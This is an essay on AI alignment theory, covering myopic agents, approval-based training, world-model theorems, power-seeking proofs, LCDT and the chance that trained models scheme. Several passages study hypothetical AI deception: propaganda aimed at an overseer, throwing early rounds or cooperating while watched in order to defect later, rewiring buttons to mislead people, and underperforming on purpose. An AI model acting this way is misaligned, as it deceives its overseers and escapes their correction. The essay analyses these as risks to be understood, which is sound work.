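Ngo argued that manipulation is possible even when the overseer doesn't wait. He imagined an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, and the propaganda in that prediction may persuade the overseer. A vaguer prediction would be safer, but an overseer training an agent to build a rocket must foresee which nuts and bolts the rocket will need months later. Ngo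 doubted that anyone could predict this well without recreating the manipulation. His argument is strongest for tasks like the rocket, where an action's value depends on fine detail much later, and weaker for the road, where the overseer needs only one probability.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that perfect approval can be converted into perfect reward, and that one-step training need not produce an agent that thinks only one step ahead. But he defended approval because he thought it was easier to give safely. He argued that a small error in a reward function can make a catastrophic policy the best one, whereas a small error in approval is unlikely to. He pointed to a boat-racing game in which an agent had learned to go in circles instead of racing, which a person judging each action would not have approved of.

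Similarly, suppose the mining company mistakenly rewards the agent for every tonne it loads at the port. A far-sighted agent may load and unload the same ore forever. An overseer who must approve each action will object the first time the agent unloads the ore.

Ngo replied that an overseer could be just as mistaken about approval. If an overseer approves of actions because they help the agent collect more berries, the agent will also learn to gain whatever power helps it do so. Shah answered that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world would disapprove. Ngo thought an overseer could penalise the same behaviour through rewards.

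Shah and Ngo traced their disagreement to whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought people usually do. Most people reject killing one person to give their organs to five others, and he doubted that they reach that view by predicting outcomes. Ngo was thinking of agents that invent new strategies, which people have no rules or habits for judging. Shah expected the overseer to be more capable than the agent, for example because copies of the agent help a human judge it. He thought such an overseer would recognise any strategy the agent could find. He agreed that if the agent is more capable, the overseer probably has to look at consequences.

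If Shah is right about rules, an agent can earn some approval with less knowledge of the long run. For example, if an overseer disapproves of all roads on flood plains, the agent can learn to avoid them without forecasting anything. But the company will then miss the profitable exceptions, and a rival that can forecast floods will take them, so in a competitive business the company will need to forecast floods too.

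### The same scores from different reasoning

Hubinger agreed that one-step training on a Q-function is no different from learning the Q-function directly, but replied that the agents it could produce may still differ internally. For instance, the email model that imitates Evan and the one that pursues the contract get the same scores as long as Evan makes no mistakes during training. Ngo and Hubinger can both be right, because Ngo's equivalence is about which actions training favours and Hubinger's point is about why an agent takes them.

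Hubinger thought imitation also avoids the trap in the novel example. The overseer writes its best paragraph, and the training process scores the agent on how closely its paragraph matches the overseer's. Nobody has to predict what the agent's paragraph would lead to, so the agent isn't rewarded for propaganda unless the overseer would have written it too. Ngo found this reasonable but did not expect imitation to be competitive.

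A task's length alone is not a good reason to dismiss imitation. The worry is that an imitator's mistakes accumulate over a long task, because an early slip takes it into situations that the expert never demonstrated, where it makes more mistakes. In the older analysis, the number of demonstrations needed could grow with the square of the task's length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved a better bound for imitators whose penalty at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the expert's action. If the expert is deterministic and the imitator uses one policy for all steps, its shortfall in total reward is at most roughly R × log|Π| / n, where R is the highest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of demonstrations. The task's length matters only if it raises R, so when each step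 can earn its own reward, a task twice as long needs about twice as many demonstrations instead of four times. The bound assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidates, and if the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the length. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

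### How choices reveal a model of the world

The mining company can find out what chance its agent gives the river of staying low by changing the price of ore and comparing a series of decisions, since no single decision reveals the number. If the agent builds when selling pays 1.9 and sells when selling pays 2.1, it is acting as though that chance is about 20%.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) formalized this kind of reasoning in *General agents contain world models*. They proved that if an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of long tasks, someone who sees only its choices can reconstruct a model of its environment. This world model consists of transition probabilities, the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

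The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its probabilities never change.
- The agent can see the current state, and can eventually get from any state to any other.
- The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal may ask for a state now, next or eventually, for several such things in order, or for either of two alternatives.
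- For every goal with up to n steps in sequence, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues call n the depth of the goal and δ the failure rate.

If P is a true transition probability and P̂ is the estimate that one can extract from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a river with P = 0.2, the largest possible errors are these:

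| Goal depth n | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

So an agent that succeeds at goals of depth 11 might have only a vague idea of the river. At depth 1,001, an agent's choices must imply a fairly close estimate of the probability, even if its success rate is only a tenth of the best possible.

Richens and colleagues extract the model by giving the agent goals that make it bet on how often an outcome will occur. Suppose the company asks the agent either to paint the depot red and then see the river stay low in at most k of 20 trials, or to paint it blue and then see the river stay low in more than k. The colour has no effect on the river, but it shows which bet the agent has taken. With p = 0.2, the chance that the river stays low in more than 3 trials is about 59%, so for k = 3 a perfect agent paints the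 depot blue. The chance that it stays low in at most 4 is about 63%, so for k = 4 the agent paints the depot red. The switch at 4 out of 20 gives an estimate of 0.2. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

An earlier argument for foresight relied on irreversible moves. This theorem assumes that the agent can always get back to any state, but the goals still make some failures final, because an agent that misses a required next step has failed the whole goal.

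Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then queried them with goals of different depths. At depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked. The agents planned with explicit world models, although the method used only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that a model can be recovered from behaviour, but it is not evidence that an agent without an explicit model would develop one.

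The bound also allows errors that are large relative to the probability of a rare event. If a landslide has a 0.001 chance of blocking the road each year, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101 could be wrong about that probability by 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a broadly capable agent must have learned the common ways its world changes. This is weaker than Hubinger's claim that a competitive agent would have to understand long-term reasoning fully.

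### Which result covers a one-step agent

Richens and colleagues also proved a theorem about myopic agents that at first seems to contradict Hubinger. They consider an agent that is optimal for every goal it must achieve immediately after its first action, and show that its choices do not narrow down what any transition probability could be. They conclude that myopic agents do not need to learn a world model.

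The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effect. If the agent's goal is for the river to be low tomorrow, and neither selling nor building affects the water, both choices are equally good whether the chance of low water is 1% or 99%, so we can't infer that chance from the agent's choice. When actions have different effects, the agent has to know which one is most likely to achieve each goal, but it can know this without knowing the probabilities.

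In the theorem about myopic agents, "myopic" means that an agent handles only immediate goals. Hubinger's agent has a one-step objective but succeeds at long tasks, such as a two-year licence negotiation. The main theorem applies regardless of an agent's training or internal objective, so it covers a one-step agent scored on Q* if that agent achieves enough deep goals.

A one-step agent can still fall outside the main theorem if it has too few goals. If the mining agent only faces one river and one price, its policy can be the single word "sell", from which we can infer only that p is probably below 0.3. A model that negotiates one kind of licence for one client is closer to this case than an AI chief executive that may receive almost any instruction. For the proof, n well-chosen goals are enough, provided the agent succeeds at different bets about the same event.

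Cifuentes (2026) proved in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that even simpler goals are enough. For example, an optimal agent can be asked to choose between one low year and seven high years in a row. If the probability of a low year is p = 0.2, the seven high years have a chance of about 0.21, so the agent chooses them. Eight high years in a row have a chance of only about 0.17, so the agent prefers one low year to eight high years. These two choices alone place p between about 0.19 and 0.20.

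Cifuentes also extended the result to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. An agent that flips a coin between two bets gets at least half the best possible success rate without knowing anything, so the proof has to exclude it.

His extension covers environments that the agent can see only partly. The result holds even if the agent can't observe the river at all, because the goals are about what the river really does. To achieve the goals used in the proof, an agent can make one informed choice at the start and then move at random until the required events have happened, though it may never learn that it has succeeded. As Cifuentes notes, this works because there is no penalty for taking a long time, and the result might fail if there were one. If the goals were about what the agent observes, it would not always need to know the underlying world. The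 theorem therefore guarantees that the agent knows some probabilities, but not that it can plan nearly as much as a real negotiation would require.

### Information in a policy and a model in the agent

Suppose the mining agent is only a price list with two lines: build below 2 and sell above 2. Anyone who knows what the road pays can work out from this list that the river has a 20% chance of staying low. But the agent doesn't calculate what the river will do, and it has no explicit model of the river to consult when it chooses.

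*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term "world model" for learned simulators and video generators, and that even a policy for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues prove only that the information is in the policy. They make no claim that the agent uses it to plan, or about what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

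A large enough table of answers would satisfy the theorem, but it would be impractical because, as Cifuentes points out, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. An explicit model of an environment with 20 states and 5 actions needs at most 2,000 probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. An agent with limited memory that can handle many goals is therefore likely to store something much closer to the model than to the table. This gives researchers a reason to expect an explicit model but doesn't prove there is one. To find out, they have to look inside the agent, as some have done with chess networks.

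We can also infer little from the theorem about what the agent wants. The theorem describes an agent that pursues whatever goal it is given, and the recovered probabilities would be the same whether the agent cared about next year's income or only about its overseer's score.

### When short-sighted choices are nearly as good

In some environments, an agent can do well by taking whatever looks best now, even without being given Q* scores. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) identified one such class, in which the expected benefit of an action never increases as the agent does more and learns more. If extra actions also never reduce the expected total, an agent that always takes the action with the largest immediate benefit achieves, in expectation, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best possible policy would.

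Suppose the mining company can install ten river gauges and reads each one before choosing where to put the next. Each new gauge adds less information than it would have earlier. At any point, the best ten gauges could together close the gap between what the company knows and the best achievable result, so at least one location must close at least a tenth of that gap on average. If the company always picks the best location, at most 90% of the gap remains on average after one gauge and 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, after ten. With more gauges to install, this upper bound on the final gap approaches 1/e, or about 37%.

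The road example does not have this property. Taking the ore to the port earns 0 without the road and 10 with it, so one action makes another more valuable. Long negotiations are often similar, because goodwill earned early makes later requests easier. Even where the guarantee applies, 63% may not be enough to compete with a rival that plans ahead, although 63% is the minimum and the short-sighted agent may do much better.

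An agent that chooses greedily may still need to forecast what happens after each choice. Golovin and Krause list viral marketing among the uses of their theory. A company can choose who gets free samples one person at a time, without planning the whole campaign, but for each choice it has to estimate how many people will eventually hear about the product from that person.

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) found that shallow planning is enough in many popular test environments. They worked out every state and transition in 155 environments without randomness, including 67 Atari games, 55 levels from a set of generated games and 33 grid worlds. They then examined how an agent would do in each environment if it took the action with the highest Q-value under a random policy, which means choosing as if it will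 act at random from then on.

Suppose that acting at random next year in the mine example means collecting the 10 half the time and doing nothing the other half. Building is then worth 5 under the random policy, more than the 3 from selling, so an agent that compares these values correctly builds. If selling were worth 6, the agent would sell, even though building leads to 10. Looking one step further ahead would correct the mistake.

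This simple rule was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments, about two-thirds. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, was also more likely to succeed where the rule was optimal. It found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 environments (77%), but in only 15 of the other 51 (29%).

Laidlaw and colleagues developed this into a measure called the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead an agent must search exhaustively if it judges everything after that by trying random continuations. In the worst case, an algorithm may have to try about half of all possible action sequences, or about 2.6 × 10⁴⁷ sequences for a task with 3 possible actions at each of 100 steps. When the effective horizon is far shorter than the full task, as it was in most of their environments, the amount of experience needed grows exponentially only with the effective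 horizon.

A short effective horizon reduces the planning an agent has to do. But the Q-value of a random policy still counts rewards to the end of the task, so the agent needs some information about distant consequences. It can get this by playing at random many times and averaging the results. The environments also make this easier than it would be in a negotiation, because they have no randomness. An agent can therefore succeed by memorising one good sequence of actions, with no model of what would happen if the other side did something new.

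## Designs for an agent that understands the long run but does not pursue it

Even a trivial design can show that an agent could know about the long run without pursuing it, though no design can show that training would produce such an agent. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (2021) describes twitch-bot, an agent that gets a utility of 1 if its next action is a twitch and 0 otherwise. Twitch-bot would still twitch if it had a perfect forecast of the next century. But it would not use the forecast, so having it would make twitch-bot no more helpful. In a useful design, the agent would need its forecast to choose its actions well.

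### Objectives about the agent's own output

In the framework that includes twitch-bot, a fixed line separates the agent from the world. Observations cross it into the agent, actions cross it into the world, and each side has its own states. An objective can score any of these. A paperclip maximiser's objective scores states of the world, while twitch-bot's scores actions. The objective of the email model that imitates Evan scores an action given an internal state, because what Evan would write depends on what the model has just read.

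The model that imitates Evan puts no value on any state of the world, now or later. A time limit does not have the same effect, because an agent that scores only the state of the world an hour from now still has a reason to seize control of the world if it can do so within the hour.

One worry about imitators is that they will try to get more computing power to imitate better. Hubinger, posting as evhub, argued that an objective about actions removes this motive. If the email model scores only the text it is producing now, an order for new servers is a bad match because Evan would not have written it.

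Hubinger added that the line must be robust, meaning that the agent keeps the same idea of what counts as its action whatever else it learns. Suppose the email model learns that a mail server reformats its text before sending it. If the model began to count the server's output as its own action, it might tamper with the server to get a closer match.

The framework also covers agents that score their whole rule for responding. One such agent picks the rule whose answers are closest to HCH's, averaged over the questions it expects to receive. This gives it a motive to seem less able than it is. People bring hard questions to a system that can answer them, so a rule that fails on hard questions may attract easy ones, on which the agent can match HCH more closely.

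An objective about actions also does not guarantee good behaviour. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that any sequence of actions fits some myopic objective. For example, an objective could give a score of 1 to each action a scheming agent would take and 0 to every other action. An agent might also have the one-step objective of doing whatever scores well in training, and it would then behave well in training for the wrong reason. Mark Xu, who wrote the post with Hubinger, thought that this was unlikely in practice. But the possibility means that an imitator's safety depends on what it imitates as well as on the form of its objective.

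### Turner's result about power

Hubinger's evidence that the form matters was a proof by Alex Turner about convergent instrumental goals, which are intermediate goals that help with many final goals. The usual examples are resources, information and better thinking, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats all of them as ways of increasing an agent's power to achieve its goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved that certain symmetries in an environment are enough for optimal policies to tend to seek power. Turner then asked what happens when the objective covers the agent's actions as well as its observations.

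Suppose an agent presses a left or a right button at each of three steps. If it presses left at the first step, its screen goes black for good. If it presses right, the screen stays on and every later press produces a different picture. The agent can see four possible sequences of pictures if the screen stays on, but only one if it goes black.

If someone scores these five sequences at random, the black one comes top only one time in five, so an optimal agent keeps the screen on for 80% of such objectives. With 20 later steps instead of two, over a million sequences would keep the screen on, and there would still be only one black sequence. Most objectives therefore favour keeping options open, which is the usual pull towards power.

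Suppose the objective also scores the presses. With the screen off, the agent can still press left or right twice, and each of the four combinations now counts as a different history. There are then four histories with the screen on and four with it off, so objectives no longer tend to favour keeping it on. Swapping the scores between the two sets turns any objective that favours keeping the screen on into one that favours switching it off.

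The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The agent has finitely many actions, observations and steps.
- The environment has no randomness. Turner expected much the same result with randomness but did not write out a proof.
- The agent chooses optimally, and it can still take every action after it has lost power.
- Any assignment of scores to histories counts as an objective.

The last assumption limits what Hubinger can conclude from the result. A typical objective of this kind is an arbitrary list of scores, and the agent that best satisfies it appears to act at random. But the class also includes "win the contract", since one can score a history by whether the contract appears in it and ignore the actions. Turner's result therefore removes a general reason to expect power-seeking from such objectives, but it doesn't show that any particular one is safe. The better argument for the Evan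 imitator is that its objective gives no score to anything that happens after the email.

Turner later judged the result correct but practically irrelevant to alignment, because it treats reward functions as goals and assumes agents are optimal. In follow-up work, Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimal agents and found that many decision-making procedures still tend to seek power if they can be redirected to different goals.

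### Why caring only about the present is not enough

An agent with the right objective may still act for the sake of the future because of how it reasons about its choices. Pressing Xu and Hubinger's button gives +1 now and −10 in the next episode. An agent that expects its predecessor to choose exactly as it does is better off by 9 if it doesn't press the button.

The match doesn't have to be perfect. If the predecessor made the same choice with probability c, pressing is worth 1 − 10c and refraining is worth −10(1 − c), so the agent refrains whenever c is above 0.55.

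Uncertainty about time can have the same effect without any assumption about copies, as in the version of the button with the 10% threshold. An agent unsure whether it is still in training could reason the same way and behave well in case it is.

*Open Problems with Myopia* has a stranger case with two buttons. The first gives the agent a reward of 1 and ends the environment. The second gives the agent −1 and its predecessor 10. The agent may press the second button because it suspects that its predecessor is simulating it to decide whether to let it exist. Without that suspicion, an agent that finds itself existing would seem to have no reason to press it.

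These agents already place no value on later reward, so a discount factor of zero cannot fix the problem. Xu and Hubinger suggested looking for a "dumb decision theory", a deliberately limited way of making decisions. An agent using it would defect against copies of itself, always assume it knows which agent it is and when it is acting, and never turn itself into another kind of agent.

Causal decision theory (CDT), which picks the action with the best causal effects, comes close to such a design. A CDT agent presses the original button because it can't affect what its predecessor did. However, it may rewrite itself to use a different decision theory if that would have better effects. It also gives up small gains for larger ones whenever its objective covers both.

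### How LCDT makes a choice

In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Shimi and Hubinger (2021) modified CDT to remove these motives. The L stands for "lonely", because the agent chooses as though its actions cannot influence anyone's decisions, including its own later ones. They wanted something stronger than a zero discount factor, and cited an experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which zero discounting did not fully remove far-sighted incentives.

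An LCDT agent goes through these steps:

1. It draws a causal graph, with a point for each event or decision and an arrow from each cause to its effect.
2. It tags every point that is an agent's decision.
3. It follows each path from its present decision to another tagged decision and cuts the last arrow, the one that enters that decision.
4. It fills the gap with a fixed prior over its own action, and averages the other agent's behaviour over that prior.
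5. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility in the edited graph, then takes that action in the real world.

Suppose the email model's goal is to win the contract, and it can send a friendly email or a sharp one. The other firm would accept with 60% probability after the friendly email and 20% after the sharp one. The model's prior gives each email a probability of 50%. After the cut, the model calculates a 40% chance of acceptance whichever email it sends, so it has no reason to prefer either.

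Now suppose the model's objective is to match Evan instead. Evan's choice of words isn't an effect of the model's email, so there is no causal arrow to cut. The model writes whatever Evan would most probably write, just as a CDT agent would.

The model can still forecast how the other firm's board would react to an offer from Evan, because LCDT cuts only the effects of the agent's own decision and leaves other people's influence on one another in place. Shimi and Hubinger also considered a version that cuts the arrows between all agents. They rejected it because it would model HCH poorly, as a group of people who each believe they can't influence the others.

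The agent makes the cuts only when choosing an action. The rest of the time, it can keep and improve an accurate model in which its emails change people's minds. This makes LCDT relevant to Hubinger's claim, because the agent can know how its actions affect people in the long run without using that knowledge to choose what to do.

### Giving up small gains for a large one

The clearest test of LCDT is iterated imitation. Suppose an agent plays ten early rounds and scores 1 in each if it matches a human's choice, which it already knows. A match in the last round scores 30. If the agent misses every early match, the last human copies its choice, so a match is certain. Otherwise the last human chooses between two options at random.

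| Strategy | Early rounds | Last round | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match throughout | 10 | 30 × ½ = 15 | 25 |
| Fail all ten early rounds | 0 | 30 | 30 |

A CDT agent that values the total fails the early rounds on purpose, much as a deceptive agent behaves falsely in training to get what it wants later. In the LCDT agent's edited graph, its early choices don't affect the last human, so they don't change the value of the last round, while each early match adds 1. The LCDT agent therefore matches in all ten rounds. Its actual expected total is 25, 5 less than the CDT agent's. The designers intend this loss because they want an agent that doesn't sacrifice early rounds for a later gain.

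The result holds whichever prior fills the gap, but only if the cut comes at the first decision. Shimi and Hubinger looked at a version in which the agent's influence can pass through one other decision before the cut. That agent already fails the early rounds, because each early choice leads directly to the last human.

Another test uses an agent that can't tell whether it is in training or already deployed. In the simplest version, it passes one training point and then one deployment point, and at each it can cooperate or defect. Defecting in training gives 1 and ends the game. Defecting in deployment gives 4, and cooperating at both gives 0. If the agent defects with probability p wherever it is, its expected utility is

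p + 4p(1 − p) = 5p − 4p²

This is highest at p = 5/8, at about 1.56. Shimi and Hubinger give the best probability as one third, which is the answer to the classic absent-minded driver puzzle but doesn't follow from the payoffs in their version. With either probability, the agent sometimes cooperates in training so that it can defect later.

The LCDT agent always defects. It calculates that its choice makes no difference at the training point, because the effect there passes through an overseer, and that defecting is the better choice at the deployment point. So it defects at the first opportunity, while the trainers are watching, and gets only 1. This lets the trainers see its aims, which are no better than before.

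LCDT also removes a reason for an imitator to simplify what it imitates. If the email model were a CDT agent and could edit its internal model of Evan, it would make Evan always answer "yes", because that answer is easy to match. An LCDT agent would see no benefit in this edit because it assumes its actions cannot affect the simulated Evan's choices.

### What the agent can no longer do

Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that an LCDT agent cannot usefully ask a person to open a door, since it assumes that asking will not affect what the person does. For the same reason, such an agent cannot learn to please an overseer who reads its work and then scores it. In its edited graph every answer gets the same score, so it has no reason to give a good one. The mining agent that chose well because an overseer scored each action by Q* would lose that advantage if it used LCDT, unless a fixed formula calculated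 the scores.

Koen Holtman, who has worked on similar designs, pointed out in the comments that the agent could do well if its reward came from a sensor. It could also be safer than an ordinary agent around bystanders, because it would have no incentive to manipulate them. But negotiating a licence consists mostly of influencing people. Shimi and Hubinger therefore based their case for competitiveness on using LCDT agents to simulate something else, such as HCH.

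LCDT does not rule out long-term plans that avoid other agents. An agent that values paperclips might start building a factory today if it expects its later self to carry on. It can't influence what its later self decides, but it can make the world more convenient for that self. Steven Byrnes saw a dilemma in choosing the agent's prior about its later actions. If the agent expects to do nothing after this moment, it won't start long plans, but it also won't gather information or think a problem through in stages. If it expects to keep choosing as it does now, long-term planning returns. Shimi accepted that this was a problem for agents that solve tasks directly, and again relied on simulation.

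LCDT also depends on tagging agents correctly. If the graph represents the other firm's negotiator as a collection of molecules rather than as an agent, her decisions go untagged, and LCDT does not stop the email model from deceiving her. Shimi and Hubinger hoped that a good world model would contain the concept of an agent anyway. They also suggested teaching the system to imitate how people attribute intentions, since people tend to see too many agents rather than too few. They did not provide a way to test whether the tags were right under either approach. Having to specify what an agent is also makes the design more complex, which is why Hubinger found LCDT less natural than he wanted.

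### Collman's objections

Joe Collman, another commenter, doubted that an agent could make sense of a world in which its actions never affect anyone's options. Suppose a man is flying a kite and can move it left, move it right or wave his arms angrily. An LCDT agent is considering burning the kite, and its prior probability of doing so is 10%. Even after burning the kite, the agent must assume a 90% chance that the man has all three options. It could end up 99% sure that the kite is gone and 80% sure that the man is still flying it.

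Holtman replied that the calculation would still produce an answer. In the agent's forecast, the man might go on moving his hands as though he held a kite. But Holtman agreed that a nonsensical forecast can lead to a nonsensical choice. Hubinger was willing to accept the incoherence because it appears only when the agent chooses, and he thought the agent could still simulate HCH safely. He asked what harm the incoherence would do, and Collman suggested that the agent might delete itself to free disk space, because it would assume that its future self would produce the same output anyway.

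Collman also described a way to mislead someone without influencing their decision. Suppose a person is about to choose between two buttons, and the agent swaps the wires behind them. LCDT cuts the arrow from the agent to the person's choice but leaves the arrow from the agent to the wiring. The agent can therefore predict which button the person will press and wire the buttons to produce the result it wants.

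Shimi called this open defection rather than deception because the agent would see no point in hiding what it had done, and Collman agreed that it wouldn't try to. But if trainers correct every case they notice, only the tricks they miss will survive, even though the agent never tried to conceal anything. This weakens the main safety argument for LCDT, which is that bad aims will show up in training.

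His most damaging objection is about simulation, the one job LCDT was supposed to be competitive at. HCH consists of people consulting people, so a program that simulates it will probably contain parts that count as agents. When the email model considers changing one part of its simulation, it must assume that the change can't affect how those agents behave or whether they exist. In the discussion of evhub's post, Collman wrote that LCDT removes the incentives it is meant to remove, but that he expected it to be "too broken to do anything useful".

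Hubinger answered that the agent has to learn which of its own computations to treat as agents, and that any agent using CDT faces a similar problem. This may be solvable, but the agent would then be free to influence whatever it does not treat as an agent. The designers would need a rule that exempts the simulated Evan while still protecting the real one, and neither Shimi nor Hubinger provided one.

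### Where the foresight comes from

LCDT is a rule for choosing an action once the agent has a causal graph. In the benchmark problems, someone draws the graph by hand. A real email model would need a graph detailed enough to predict what Evan would write during a two-year negotiation, and nearly all of the model's ability would come from that graph.

If engineers give an LCDT agent a finished simulation of Evan, the agent has little to do except copy the simulation's output. Whether the system is safe then depends mostly on how the engineers made the simulation. If the agent has to build the simulation itself, it must decide what to read, what to practise and how to change its own thinking. It would have to make those choices for the sake of later ones, and LCDT gives it no reason to do so.

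An outside training process could build the simulation instead, as gradient descent builds the knowledge in present networks. The agent would then have the ability, but LCDT's guarantees would not cover the process that produced it. Training might put a planner with its own aims inside the part that predicts Evan, and the decision rule would output whatever text that planner produced. Shimi hoped that the causal graph would at least be easier to inspect than an ordinary network, since one could see which part represented the human. Collman replied that the graph might contain only a single opaque box labelled HCH, with an input and an output.

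The objection leaves open whether an agent can understand the long run without pursuing it. A system could, without contradiction, combine an accurate, harmless simulator with an LCDT rule that uses it. But LCDT accounts for only the system's last step, and the conservation law implies that the long-range reasoning happens earlier.

### Market making and imitative generalisation

Hubinger thought imitating HCH was probably too weak, so he needed objectives that would let a myopic agent do more. One such objective is market making, in which a model predicts what a person will conclude about a question after seeing the arguments. A second model, the trader, offers arguments that will shift the prediction. Each argument should bring the prediction closer to what the person would believe after hearing all of them.

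In the 2021 thread, Hubinger suspected that a myopic optimiser would not deceive anyone in either role, but that it would exploit weaknesses in human approval. For example, the trader might persuade the person with an unsound argument. He considered this less serious than deception and hoped that testing could correct it, because a model that isn't deceptive won't hide its failures from the testers.

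LCDT does not fit this scheme well. The trader is useful because its arguments change what a person concludes, but an LCDT trader would assume that they don't, so it would have no reason to choose a good argument over a bad one.

Imitative generalisation, in which the agent reports the hypothesis with the best combination of HCH's prior and fit to the data, might work with LCDT if the prior is a fixed function that the agent can consult. If HCH instead reads the agent's hypothesis and then rates it, LCDT cuts the arrow to the rating and the agent becomes indifferent. A fixed prior avoids this problem because there is no such arrow. Hubinger did not expect the final design to look much like LCDT. He hoped to find a simpler kind of myopic agent by studying optimisers whose objectives cover only their own actions, but in 2021 he had only sketched what it might be.

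## Whether training would find such an agent

An LCDT agent that imitated Evan would understand long-term consequences without pursuing long-term goals. TekhneMakre thought training was very unlikely to produce such an agent. In the comments on evhub's post, he had argued that far-sighted behaviour leads by default to far-sighted thought, then to far-sighted values, and then to deception.

The step from behaviour to thought is the best supported, because the conservation law and Turner's point about hidden obstacles both favour it. However, a person or a table can sometimes supply the foresight instead of the agent.

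TekhneMakre argued much less for the step from thought to values, and conceded that the case for it might still have to be made. He was more confident that an agent with such values could pursue them effectively, because a competitive imitator already knows how to plan. He expected such values because he thought harmless planning programs lie close to harmful ones. This is an intuition, and he offered no way to measure the distance.

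The argument that long-run values lead to deception needs further conditions, and Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets out several. The agent must understand that it is in training and expect to gain enough by waiting. Good behaviour must also actually protect its goals, which training might go on changing anyway. Carlsmith defines a schemer as a model that does well in training largely in order to gain power later for itself or other AIs. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and has been trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks.

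Three steps that each hold by default are less likely to all hold than any one of them is alone. If each step held 90% of the time, given the one before, all three would hold about 73% of the time. That would be an alarming forecast, but it would still allow many exceptions, and Hubinger needed only an exception that people could aim for.

Hubinger had already granted that long-run values were likely by default. TekhneMakre then set out three conditions for avoiding them: the model must really be trying only to imitate Evan, it must not pursue other aims by accident, and training must never lead it into harmful planning. He thought the third was at risk because training corrects a model only enough to get good answers on the training examples. Hubinger replied that LCDT already met the first two conditions and that the third was "where all the action is".

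His plan for meeting it was a kind of induction. Developers would first build a tool that can recognise a myopic model, provided the model isn't already deceptive. Very early in training, before the model is capable of deception, they would use the tool to steer it towards myopia. From then on they would use a training procedure that never makes a myopic model non-myopic. If the email model starts out myopic and each update keeps it so, it will still be myopic when it can run a two-year negotiation.

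Anthony DiGiovanni, a commenter, pointed out that the model becomes capable of deception at some point, while the tool is reliable only on models that don't deceive. Another method therefore has to show that each new version is honest, and that method might make myopia unnecessary. Hubinger's plan partly answers this by requiring the tool to work on every model that one training step could produce from a myopic one. But he had no such tool and thought building it was probably the hardest part of the plan.

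### Is myopia easier to learn than obedience?

Ngo asked why anyone should expect it to be easier to direct a model to imitate HCH than to do what people want. A model that imitates HCH has to plan for the long run anyway. Ngo thought it would more naturally pick up HCH's long-term goals than the idea of imitating HCH.

In the licence case, a model trained on thousands of Evan's emails might learn to write what Evan would write, or it might learn to pursue his goal of a good contract. The two differ only when Evan makes a mistake, so most of the emails don't favour either one in training. A model that pursues Evan's goal lacks the protection that myopia was supposed to give. If it has learned a slightly wrong version of that goal, hiding the error would help it achieve that version.

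Hubinger replied that he did not plan to train on imitation alone, and that myopia only had to be easy enough to specify, not the most natural thing to learn.

After looking at the rest of the plan, Ngo still could not see why myopia was more natural than obedience. Hubinger gave two reasons. First, people already know how to build myopic optimisers if performance doesn't matter, but they don't know how to build an optimiser that obeys people at any level of ability. Second, LCDT shows that specifying myopia is no more complex than specifying what an agent is. Hubinger expected to find a simpler specification later.

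Ngo asked which myopic optimisers he meant, and got no answer in the thread. A programmer can hand-write a program that picks the best next move, but this is little evidence about which objective a large network would learn in training.

The bound from LCDT is more useful, though it doesn't favor myopia over obedience. A model that predicts negotiators well probably already has some concept of an agent, which LCDT could reuse with little added complexity. But the model also needs a concept of what its user wants, and a specification of obedience could reuse that one. Hubinger's argument suggests that myopia is fairly simple, but doesn't show that it is simpler than the alternatives. Vivek Hebbar, who read the exchange, called the question a very important crux and suggested that the two sides debate it.

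### Putting a price on an objective

In 2022 Hebbar tried to estimate the added complexity himself, with Hubinger as his mentor. He assumed that a trained network works like a short computer program. In his model, general training gives the network a library of functions for predicting the world, and further training on a specific task adds a small program that calls those functions. Training picks at random among the programs that fit the task perfectly, and each extra bit of length halves a program's chance of being picked.

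The length depends on what the program has to name. An efficient code gives short names to things that come up often, so a name costs about

−log₂(share of all references that are to this item)

Naming a function that accounts for one reference in 32,768 takes 15 bits, and naming one that the network uses half as often takes 16. A program built from four 15-bit names takes 60 bits.

Writers on the internet may already have discussed the whole program and named it. The network would then represent it as a single concept. If it is one of the trillion best-known concepts, a pointer to it takes about log₂(10¹²), or 40 bits. This is 20 bits fewer than spelling the program out, which makes the program 2²⁰, or about a million, times more likely.

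On these assumptions, describing a dangerous program in public could make a future network more likely to adopt it. Hebbar therefore put his comparison of particular programs where web crawlers would have trouble reading it, but published the method and a summary of the results.

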